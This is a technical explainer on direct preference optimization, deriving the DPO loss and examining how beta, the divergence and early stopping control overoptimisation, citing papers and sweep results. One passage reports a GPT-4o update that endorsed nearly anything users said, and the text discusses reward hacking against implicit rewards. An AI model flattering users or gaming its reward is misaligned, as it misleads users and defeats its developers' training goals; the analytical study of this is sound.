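# Beta, the choice of divergence and early stopping as controls on overoptimisation in direct preference optimization

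## What does DPO optimise, and what does it mean for it to degrade?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model to human preferences. Each training example is a comparison, made up of a prompt, two responses and a judgement of which response is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model to score responses, then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO has no separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons with an ordinary classification loss.

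With both methods, training past some point makes the responses worse even though the training loss keeps improving. A developer who uses DPO has three controls over this decline: the coefficient beta, which sets how strongly training penalises the model for departing from its starting point; the divergence, which measures that departure; and when training stops. Explaining these controls takes some mathematics, most of it elementary.

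### Preferences and the penalised objective

Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune the model on good example answers. They keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and train another copy, the policy $\pi_\theta$, on the preference data. The policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Each preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, where $w$ and $l$ stand for "win" and "lose".

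Both RLHF and DPO assume that behind the judgements lies a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good each response is, which nobody observes. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects this number to the choices people make:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

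If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. DPO relies on the fact that these probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change them.

In RLHF the reward model supplies an estimate of $r$, and the policy then maximises

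$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in its reverse form: the average runs over the trained model's own outputs. A response that the policy gives often and the reference almost never gives is therefore expensive, while a response that the policy has dropped costs little. The forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs instead, and there dropping a response is what costs. The penalty exists because a reward estimate is trustworthy only for responses like those on which someone fitted it. Beta is the price of each unit of divergence.

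*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that optimising this objective by reinforcement learning requires keeping four models in memory at once, compared with two for DPO.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, put the reward inside the logarithm and introduce the normalising constant $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The objective becomes

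$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x),$$

$$\text{where} \quad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are equal. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference model reweighted by the exponential of reward divided by beta. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0. Under the optimal policy, the odds in favour of the better response are 2.7 to 1 when beta is 1 and about 22,000 to 1 when beta is 0.1.

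One cannot compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. DPO turns the formula round. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

Any policy can thus stand for the reward function under which it would be optimal. Write $u$ for the probability ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The quantity $\beta \log u$ is the implicit reward of a response. It falls short of a full reward by $\beta \log Z(x)$, but this term is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is the log-ratio gap,

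$$h = \log u_w - \log u_l,$$

and the margin $\beta h$, which is the difference in implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected response. Maximum likelihood on the preference pairs then gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h)\big].$$

This is logistic regression with an unusual input. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes DPO accordingly as gradient ascent on the same constrained objective that RLHF pursues. The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does:

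$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta h)\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Each step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(-\beta h)$ is close to 1 for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin. It shrinks as the margin in favour of the chosen response grows, but never reaches zero.

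DPO is exactly equivalent to the penalised objective only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the loss reaches its true minimum, and there are enough comparisons to fix the reward of every response the policy might give. The last condition cannot realistically be met for language. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that the space of prompts and responses grows exponentially with length, and that any preference dataset covers a minuscule part of it. (Direct alignment algorithms are DPO and its relatives, which put the same margin into different loss functions.) Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. They claim to prove that the change of variables from reward to policy itself leaves DPO-type objectives with sub-optimal regularisation,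 and they propose a loss that avoids it.

### Overoptimisation

The term "overoptimisation" comes from RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use it for optimising a learned proxy for a goal so hard that results on the goal itself get worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define it more strictly as the regime in which more proxy reward means less true reward, so a plateau in true reward does not qualify. Correspondingly, overoptimisation in DPO occurs when further optimising the training objective lowers the true quality of the outputs.

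For the true reward to fall, rather than just stop rising, its relation to the proxy has to change as optimisation proceeds. Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be a shift of the outputs away from the data on which the proxy was trained. If longer answers were always better in those data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent noise in the proxy is not enough to cause a fall. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, so the true reward rises by only a fraction of each gain in the proxy. That fraction is the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the variances of the true reward and the noise. If the two variances are equal, the true reward rises half as much as the proxy and never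 falls.

True quality is hard to observe, so DPO researchers usually measure the win rate instead, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a comparison response. The judge may be a person or, more cheaply, another language model, whose own preferences affect the result.

Training metrics can look fine while a model degrades. Lambert describes an example from a deployed product in *Lecture 9*, part of a course on RLHF. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model endorse nearly anything its users told it, even though the training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics. The company withdrew the update three days after release. The example illustrates the general problem but isn't evidence about DPO in particular.

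### Why the word applies without a reward model

In RLHF, the proxy reward is a separate network that stays frozen while the policy trains, so one can plot its score against the true reward and see the gap between them grow. DPO has no such network, and Rafailov and colleagues concede that reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, is not well defined for direct alignment algorithms.

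The derivation nevertheless supplies a proxy, because the policy is its own implicit reward model. Its score, $\beta \log u$, is defined for every response, including off-data responses, which appear in no preference pair. Raising a response's probability also raises its implicit reward, so if the implicit reward of an off-data response is too high, the policy already produces that response too often. In RLHF, the policy must first sample the response and receive the inflated score, and a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples can limit the effect. Ordinary DPO draws no samples from the policy during training.

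An example from Rafailov and colleagues shows how such errors arise. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The data contain two contradictory judgements, one that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ and one that $y_2$ beats $y_1$, and no comparisons involving $y_3$. The loss is lowest at $h = 0$, which requires only that $y_1$ and $y_2$ remain equally likely. A policy with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 therefore has the same loss as one with 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. The second policy almost always gives the response that no one has judged, and its implicit reward for that response exceeds the others' by $4.6\beta$.

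The contradiction simplifies the minimum, but the loss would not fully determine the probabilities without it either. Suppose the data contain only the judgement that $y_1$ beats $y_2$. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for $y_1$, $y_2$ and a third response give the same log-ratio gap as 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89. The second set makes the chosen response much less likely than it was under the reference, yet DPO's loss is the same in both cases. With a realistic vocabulary there are far more possible responses than preference pairs, so Rafailov and colleagues describe the problem as heavily under-constrained.

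This argument proves that bad solutions exist among the good ones, but not that training finds them. A neural network cannot set each probability freely, and its starting point, its architecture and the path of the optimiser all favour some solutions over others. If the loss does not distinguish a good policy from a bad one, factors such as these must determine which one training reaches.

### How it differs from overfitting

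Overfitting, in the ordinary sense, is a gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data of the same kind. A model that has memorised its preference pairs ranks those pairs correctly but new ones poorly, so testing it on held-out pairs reveals the overfitting. Gao and colleagues treat this as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

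DPO can overoptimise without overfitting. A policy may rank held-out pairs as well as before and still write worse answers, because the held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, while quality depends on what the policy now generates. In the three-response example, a thousand new comparisons of $y_1$ with $y_2$ would give no information about the probability mass on $y_3$. Researchers do not distinguish the two terms carefully. Xiao and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness on unfamiliar prompts to overfitting to the preference pairs, and Rafailov and colleagues use both terms, sometimes for the same curves.

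The amount of data matters to both problems, and Aouad and colleagues have worked out how much improvement a given amount can support. They maximise a proxy subject to a KL budget $K$, a cap on the distance from the reference, which does the work that the penalty does in the objective above. With $M$ comparisons, the average gain in true reward over the reference is at most

$$\varsigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

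where $\varsigma$ is the standard deviation of true rewards and $p$ the share of all responses that are admissible answers to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, extra distance from the reference cannot buy anything. The logarithm grows slowly: for 100,000 comparisons and $p = 1$ it is about 12, and ten times the data adds only 2.3. The bound holds for any way of using the comparisons, but it rests on a severe assumption, that the rewards of different responses are independent, so that a comparison teaches nothing about responses outside it. Language models do generalise from one response to similar ones, so the bound is better as a guide to the shape of the relation than as a budget for an actual run.

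### Where the three controls enter

The margin in the DPO loss is beta times the log-ratio gap between the chosen and rejected responses. A margin of 2 corresponds to 88% confidence in the chosen response. With beta at 0.5, the policy reaches that margin at a gap of 4, where the odds of the chosen over the rejected response are 55 times those under the reference. With beta at 0.1, it needs a gap of 20, and the odds must grow by a factor of nearly 500 million. With a small beta, the policy can therefore move much further from the reference, and must do so to reach the same confidence.

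The choice of divergence determines which function DPO applies to the probability ratio $u$. The reverse KL is the average of $u \log u$ under the reference model. The derivative of $u \log u$ is $\log u + 1$, and the 1 cancels between the two responses, which leaves the logarithm in $h$. If another suitable convex function $f$ replaces $u \log u$, the implicit reward uses $f'(u)$ instead of the logarithm.

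The formula does not specify when to stop training. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so $u = 1$ for every response, $h = 0$ for every pair, and the loss is $\log 2$ whatever the value of beta. As the policy moves away from the reference, quality typically rises and then falls. Two runs with the same data, beta and divergence can end at different distances from the reference because one took more or larger steps. Lambert recalls that after DPO's release practitioners took a while to find settings that worked, in particular surprisingly low learning rates.

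## What does beta control, and when does it fail to keep the model near its reference?

Beta weights the divergence penalty in the penalised objective, but the DPO loss has no divergence term, and there beta multiplies the log-ratio gap $h$. The two roles coincide at the exact optimum, under the conditions of the derivation. How well beta keeps a real model near its reference depends on how far real data and training depart from those conditions.

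### The gap that beta sets

Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses and a share $p$ of them prefers $y_1$. Averaged over their judgements, the DPO loss for this pair is

$$-p \log \sigma(\beta h) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\beta h),$$

where $h$ is the gap in favour of $y_1$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(\beta h) = p$, so the loss is lowest at

$$h^* = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

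The logarithm is the log-odds of the preference. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give the general result that the loss reaches its minimum only when the margin equals the log-odds for essentially every pair.

If $y_1$ wins 90% of comparisons, its odds of winning are 9 to 1 and the fitted margin is $\ln 9 = 2.197$, whatever the value of beta. The gap is this margin divided by beta. At a beta of 0.5, the gap is 4.39 nats (units of natural logarithm), and the policy multiplies the reference model's odds of producing $y_1$ over the other response by 81. At a beta of 0.1, the gap is 21.97 nats and the policy multiplies those odds by about 3.5 billion.

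| Share preferring $y_1$ | Margin | Gap at beta 0.5 | Gap at beta 0.1 | Gap at beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.81 | 4.05 | 40.5 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.77 | 13.9 | 139 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.39 | 22.0 | 220 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 9.19 | 46.0 | 460 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the same relation in terms of classifiers. They write the DPO policy's predicted preference as $\sigma(\beta(z - \gamma))$, where $z$ is the log-odds of the chosen over the rejected response under the policy and $\gamma$ is the same log-odds under the reference. Beta is then an inverse temperature. A classifier's temperature divides its scores before they become probabilities, so a high temperature brings the probabilities closer to 50%. A small beta is a high temperature,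 so $z$ and $\gamma$ must be further apart to give the same predicted preference. But this temperature applies only to the preference prediction. The policy generates text by sampling from its own probabilities, so the full gap of 22 nats takes effect even though the annotators were split 9 to 1.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, adds that this temperature, the coefficient in the DPO loss, is the ratio $\lambda/s$, where $\lambda$ is the intended strength of the divergence penalty and $s$ is the scale of the noise in annotators' judgements. The usual formulation sets $s$ to 1, so a developer who chooses a beta also makes an assumption about how noisy the annotators are.

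Beta also affects the speed of training. For a single preference pair, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap $h$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, which equals $-\beta/2$ at the start, when $h = 0$ for every pair. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with betas from 0.0005 to 0.01 and found that the size of the first gradient was proportional to beta to within about 2%. With plain gradient descent, halving beta therefore halves the first step.

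The gap stops growing when the gradients from opposing judgements cancel. In the 90% example, this happens at a margin of 2.197, where each judgement for $y_1$ pushes the gap up with weight $0.1\beta$ and each judgement against it pushes the gap down with weight $0.9\beta$. They cancel because judgements for $y_1$ are nine times as common. Disagreement among annotators therefore limits the gap. The reference model only sets the zero point from which the loss measures the gap, and the loss has no separate term that pulls the policy back towards it.

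### A loss without a divergence

A KL penalty computed on the policy's own outputs limits how far the policy can move from the reference model. The policy that maximises average reward minus beta times the KL divergence must score at least as well on that objective as the reference, whose divergence is zero. Its divergence from the reference therefore cannot exceed its gain in average reward divided by beta. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and beta is 0.1, the divergence is at most 10 nats, however inaccurate the reward model is on unfamiliar responses.

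This argument does not apply to a policy that merely has a low DPO loss. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, while the KL divergence depends on everything the policy might generate. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that RLHF can guarantee performance with preference data of limited coverage because it keeps the reverse KL bounded, whereas the corresponding guarantee for DPO requires much wider coverage. The paper also proposes a hybrid method, HyPO, which samples unlabelled responses from the current policy at every step and uses them to add a KL term to the DPO loss, with a coefficient separate from beta. HyPO therefore has to generate text during training, which DPO does not.

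### One judgement per pair

The last row of the table describes a common situation, because preference datasets often contain only one judgement for each pair, which is unanimous by default. The share that DPO fits is then 100%, so the log-odds are infinite, and so is the optimal gap at every positive beta.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, built their criticism of DPO on this point. If people prefer $y$ to $y'$ 80% of the time, the right gap at a beta of 0.1 is about 14 nats. But if only one annotator labels the pair, they will probably choose $y$, and the policy that minimises the loss then gives $y'$ a probability of zero, whatever beta is. Adding annotators helps only slowly, because three independent ones would still all choose $y$ about half the time.

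"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" traces beta's failure to keep the model near its reference to the way DPO values preference probabilities. In the paper's general objective, the policy maximises the average of some increasing function $\Psi$ of the probability that annotators prefer its response, minus the KL penalty. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both correspond to using the log-odds as $\Psi$. Raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.9% then adds slightly more to the objective than raising it from 50% to 90%. Because the log-odds grow without limit as the probability approaches 100%, a KL penalty with a finite coefficient cannot offset them.

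RLHF should in principle have the same defect. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it avoids the defect in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits. Fitting unanimous labels perfectly would require infinite rewards, but the trained reward model gives finite ones, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy near the reference. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

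Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the preference probability itself for $\Psi$, which cannot exceed 1. In the notation used here, the resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

IPO's target for the gap is finite: 1 nat at a beta of 0.5 and 5 nats at 0.1. If the gap overshoots the target, the gradient changes sign and shrinks it. DPO's gradient never changes sign for a pair with one judgement. When two responses are equally likely under the reference and one is always preferred, IPO's optimum gives the preferred response a probability of 73% at a beta of 0.5 and 99.3% at 0.1, while DPO's optimum gives it 100% at both.

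Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also compared the methods by training small policies to choose among three actions. The data contained one judgement for each pair of actions, and together the judgements ranked the actions consistently. Over 18,000 optimisation steps, DPO converged on the top-ranked action at every coefficient they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference when the coefficient was larger. The test used no language model and made far more passes over the data than any developer would, so it confirms what DPO converges towards but doesn't show how close an ordinary run comes to it.

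A finite target can prevent the policy from correcting the reference model's ranking errors. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than $1/(2\beta)$ nats, a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly. At a beta of 0.1, if the reference favours the rejected response by 8 nats, the zero-loss policy still favours it by 3 nats, or odds of about 20 to 1. A response's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens, so differences this large are not necessarily rare.

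IPO can also still fail to control the probability of responses missing from the data. In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider three responses, only two of which appear in the data. The IPO loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two, and every policy with that ratio minimises the loss, however much probability it gives the third.

### Off-data responses

Rafailov and colleagues prove a general form of this result for DPO and its relatives, by treating the loss as a regression with too few equations. Give every combination of prompt and response its own coordinate, and let $\ell$ be the vector of all the log-ratios $\log u$. For preference pair $i$, let $q_i$ be a vector with $+1$ at the chosen response, $-1$ at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The gap for that pair is $q_i^\top \ell$, and the loss over the dataset is

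$$\sum_i -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, q_i^\top \ell\big).$$

Stacking the vectors $q_i$ gives a matrix $Q$ with one row for each preference pair and one column for each possible combination of prompt and response. $Q$ has far more columns than rows, so its null space contains non-zero vectors $a$, for which $Qa = 0$. Adding such a vector to $\ell$ changes the policy but doesn't change any of the gaps, so the loss stays the same.

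The proposition, which Rafailov and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Hejna and colleagues, requires that some non-zero vector in the null space involve only responses that occur in the data, and that every prompt have at least one response that does not occur there. The loss then has infinitely many minima that put weight on off-data responses. To construct one, we start from any minimum and add a null-space vector that lowers the log-probability of some judged response. The probabilities no longer sum to 1, so we assign the remainder to off-data responses. Neither step changes the loss, because the added vector is in the null space and the columns of $Q$ for off-data responses contain only zeros.

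In the earlier three-response example, two contradictory judgements compare $y_1$ with $y_2$ and none involves $y_3$. The rows of $Q$ are $(1, -1, 0)$ and $(-1, 1, 0)$, so the vector $(-1, -1, 0)$ lies in its null space. The policy can therefore lower the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ by the same factor, however large, and move that probability to $y_3$. No value of beta discourages this, because beta multiplies only the difference between the log-ratios of $y_1$ and $y_2$, which does not change. A real KL penalty would discourage it, because the reverse KL from the uniform reference is 0.32 nats for probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and 0.99 nats for 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, although the DPO loss is the same.

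Any preference dataset meets the condition on judged responses, because lowering the log-probabilities of all the judged responses to a prompt by the same amount never changes the differences between them. Rafailov and colleagues consider this condition the harder one to meet, and they use contradictory judgements to meet it. Those judgements matter instead because, without them, the optimal gap would be infinite and the loss would have no minimum for the argument to start from.

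To see whether training produces such solutions, Rafailov and colleagues built a toy version of text generation in which a policy starts at the root of a tree and chooses one of three actions at each state, as a language model chooses tokens. The policy was a recurrent neural network. They fine-tuned it on three demonstrated paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of those paths. They did this with DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC, at betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The networks generally moved a substantial share of their probability to paths outside the data, often to a few of them, and the probability of the paths in the preference pair could fall sharply. The trends were similar at all three betas.

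DPO's results varied from run to run. In one run the network kept much of its probability on the preferred path, but three more runs with the same beta gave noisy and differing curves. Rafailov and colleagues take this variation as a sign that the loss has many solutions. Training on a single preference deliberately exaggerates the scarcity of data, so the experiment shows that a trained network can drift to off-data responses but doesn't estimate how far a language model would drift.

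Rafailov and colleagues also suggest how a small beta could make the drift worse. One can read a DPO policy as assigning each partial response a value equal to a soft maximum over the values of the possible next tokens. Suppose two tokens are equally likely under the reference and have values of 1 and 0. The soft maximum is 0.62 at a beta of 1 and 0.93 at a beta of 0.1. With a small beta, the value of a partial response depends almost entirely on its highest-valued continuation, so if the policy overestimates an unfamiliar token, the error carries back to the partial responses that lead to it. This is an interpretation of their results, and they did not test it separately.

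### Do shared parameters and finite training supply the constraint?

The proposition assumes that each probability can vary independently, and the argument about infinite gaps assumes that training runs to completion. A defender of DPO can reply that a language model's shared parameters, its initialisation at the reference model and the limited number of training steps provide the constraint that the loss lacks.

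The three-response example supports this reply. Training begins at the uniform reference, where the two contradictory judgements produce equal and opposite gradients. If each step averages over both, the policy never moves, so gradient descent from the reference does not reach the policy that puts 98% on $y_3$, even though that policy is a minimum of the loss.

With other data, shared parameters can carry a policy towards off-data responses. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) works out the DPO update for a log-linear policy, in which

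$$\log u = v^\top \phi(x,y) - \log Z_v(x),$$

where $\phi$ lists the features of a response and $v$ holds the trained parameters. The gap for a pair is $v^\top \delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference in features between the chosen and the rejected response, and each gradient step moves $v$ along $\delta$ with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta v^\top \delta)$. An off-data response rises or falls according to how well its features align with $\delta$.

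Suppose the model's only feature is length. A rejected response has length 1, the chosen one length 2 and an off-data response length 3, and all three are equally likely under the reference. Annotators prefer length 2 to length 1 in 90% of comparisons. At a beta of 0.5, the fitted model makes each response 81 times as likely as the one a unit shorter. The off-data response ends with 98.8% of the probability, and the chosen response falls from 33% to 1.2%. At a beta of 5, the off-data response gets 49% and the chosen response 31%. Raising beta restrains the off-data response because one parameter moves all three probabilities. But at any beta, the off-data response gains the most probability, even though no annotator has judged it.

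Length is a realistic choice of feature. When Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log-ratios of models' own samples on sample length, length explained much more of the variation in a 1-billion-parameter model than in models with 2.8 or 6.9 billion. Greater capacity may therefore make this kind of extrapolation less crude.

The case that beta keeps the model near its reference is stronger when beta is large. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses policies whose log-probabilities vary smoothly with their parameters. To a first approximation, the implicit reward of any response is at most a constant times beta times the distance the parameters have moved from the reference. Fitting a given reward difference at a larger beta therefore takes a smaller movement, of order $1/\beta$. The KL divergence grows with the square of the movement, so it shrinks roughly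 as $1/\beta^2$. This applies to responses outside the preference data as well as to judged ones. However, the argument requires finite reward differences, and fitting a pair that has only one judgement requires an infinite difference.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, study what happens in that case. They approximate the network by a linear function of its parameters near the starting point and assume that some change of parameters ranks every training pair correctly. Each pair then has a fixed vector

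$$\Phi_i = \beta\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big),$$

taken at the start of training, and the total update is a sum of these vectors, each weighted by how long its pair remained hard. As training continues, the direction of the update converges to the one that gives the largest possible margin on the worst-ranked pair for a parameter change of a given size.

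Their result removes much of the ambiguity in the rank-deficiency proposition, because the starting point and the shared parameters together determine one direction among the many that fit the data. That direction doesn't depend on the quality of the outputs, their KL divergence from the reference, or beta, which multiplies every $\Phi_i$ by the same factor and so changes only the speed of training. The policy never settles at a point along this direction, because larger parameter changes always lower the loss further. Small models approach the limit slowly. For GPT-2 models trained on 1,000 pairs, the tenth of pairs with the most accumulated weight held about 11% of the total at first and 40 to 44% after 1,000 epochs (passes over the data).

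What keeps the gap finite in an ordinary run, then, is that training ends. Kruzhilov models this by supposing that a pair stops moving once its gradient weight falls below some tolerance $\tau$, which stands for the noise in the gradients, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Solving $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h) = \tau$ gives a final gap of

$$h = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right) \qquad \text{for } \beta > 2\tau.$$

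When $\beta$ is below $2\tau$, the gradient is too weak from the start and the policy barely moves from the reference. Above $2\tau$, the final gap rises to a peak near $\beta = 4.6\tau$ and then declines. This contradicts the usual belief that a smaller $\beta$ always permits more movement. In Kruzhilov's runs, which used plain gradient descent, the KL divergence was higher at $\beta = 0.002$ than at smaller or larger values. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each step by the size of recent gradients, partly hide the effect unless $\beta$ is very small.

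Kruzhilov infers a tolerance of about 0.0006 from his runs, so betas such as 0.1 and 0.5 lie far beyond the peak, where a smaller beta means a larger gap, as usual. With that tolerance, the formula gives final gaps of about 51 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 13 nats at 0.5. If the true preference is 90%, the correct gaps are 22 and 4.4 nats. Finite training keeps the gap finite, but the limit depends on the learning rate and schedule, not on the strength of the human preference.

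Statistical theory does not yet supply a better limit. The finite-sample guarantees of Wills and colleagues assume that true preferences are never unanimous, and they apply to scores clipped to a bounded range, whereas ordinary DPO has no clipping. The guarantees also concern how often the probability ratio of the preferred response to the other one is higher under the policy than under the reference. Wills and colleagues note that this ratio can improve while both responses lose probability, so a policy can have high accuracy by this measure and still shift far towards responses outside the data.

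In experiments with language models, Rafailov and colleagues nevertheless found that the KL divergence at the end of training clearly depended on beta for DPO, IPO and SLiC, and that IPO ended with a lower divergence than DPO at the same beta. Those runs all used the same optimiser, the same learning rate and one pass over the data. A developer who changes any of these cannot count on the same beta to give the same distance from the reference.

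## How does quality change with beta, and how is a fixed value chosen?

To find where moving further from the reference model starts to make a policy's outputs worse, researchers train the same model many times at different betas and judge what each version writes. They have to test this because the distance that beta allows does not by itself determine whether the outputs improve.

### A sweep over seven betas

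Rafailov and colleagues did this for summarisation. They used about 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, from the TL;DR dataset, and Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning each model on the same dataset, they trained it for one epoch with each of DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven betas, for 63 runs in total. (SLiC uses the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - \beta h)$, so a pair stops contributing once its margin reaches 1.) They then used a version of GPT-4 to compare each policy's summaries with those in the dataset for 256 held-out posts. They also judged four evenly spaced intermediate checkpoints.

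With all three losses, the win rate rises as the policy's KL divergence from the reference grows, then peaks and falls. The same pattern appears with forward KL instead of reverse KL. Rafailov and colleagues estimated forward KL from the fall in the log-probability of held-out chosen responses, so some fall in that probability accompanied a rising win rate, and only a larger fall accompanied a declining one.

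With small betas (loose KL budgets), the best checkpoint came after only about 25% of the epoch. After that, the win rate fell while the KL divergence kept rising. With batches of 128 pairs, a quarter of the epoch is about 180 steps, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150. These policies therefore began to deteriorate soon after the learning rate reached its full value, before they had seen most of the data. Because there were so few checkpoints, the win rate could have peaked somewhat earlier or later.

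Individual points on these plots are imprecise. A win rate measured on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so two runs that differ by 5 points may be equally good. The hump is still credible because it recurs across losses and model sizes. Rafailov and colleagues also found it with DPO and SLiC when they trained Gemma-2-2B, a newer model, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues.

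Smaller models overoptimised more. At the same betas, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger models, had lower win rates and showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimisation. A beta tuned on a small model to save money may therefore be wrong for a large one.

Quality declined less with IPO than with DPO or SLiC, and at 6.9 billion parameters IPO showed little or no overoptimisation. This may be partly because beta has a different meaning in each loss. Rafailov and colleagues wrote the IPO loss as $(\beta h - 1)^2$, which sets a target of $1/\beta$ for the gap $h$, twice the target in the original formulation. DPO keeps widening the gap beyond $1/\beta$, so IPO runs ended at lower KL divergences, where any loss should produce less overoptimisation. Showing that IPO is the better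 loss would require a higher win rate at equal KL.

DPO policies tend to exploit length, but length can't be the only feature they exploit, because the decline also occurs when training corrects for it. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise with a length correction in the objective. The correction changed the relation between KL and win rate, but the corrected runs still overoptimised, perhaps more than the ordinary runs, and did worse than them in part of the KL range.

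### A formula for the hump

Gao and colleagues had already fitted a formula to overoptimisation in RLHF, and Rafailov and colleagues applied it to their own runs. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$, the formula is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted to the data. $R$ stood for the true reward in RLHF and here stands for the GPT-4 win rate. Because the formula gives zero at $d = 0$, it makes most sense as a gain over the reference model.

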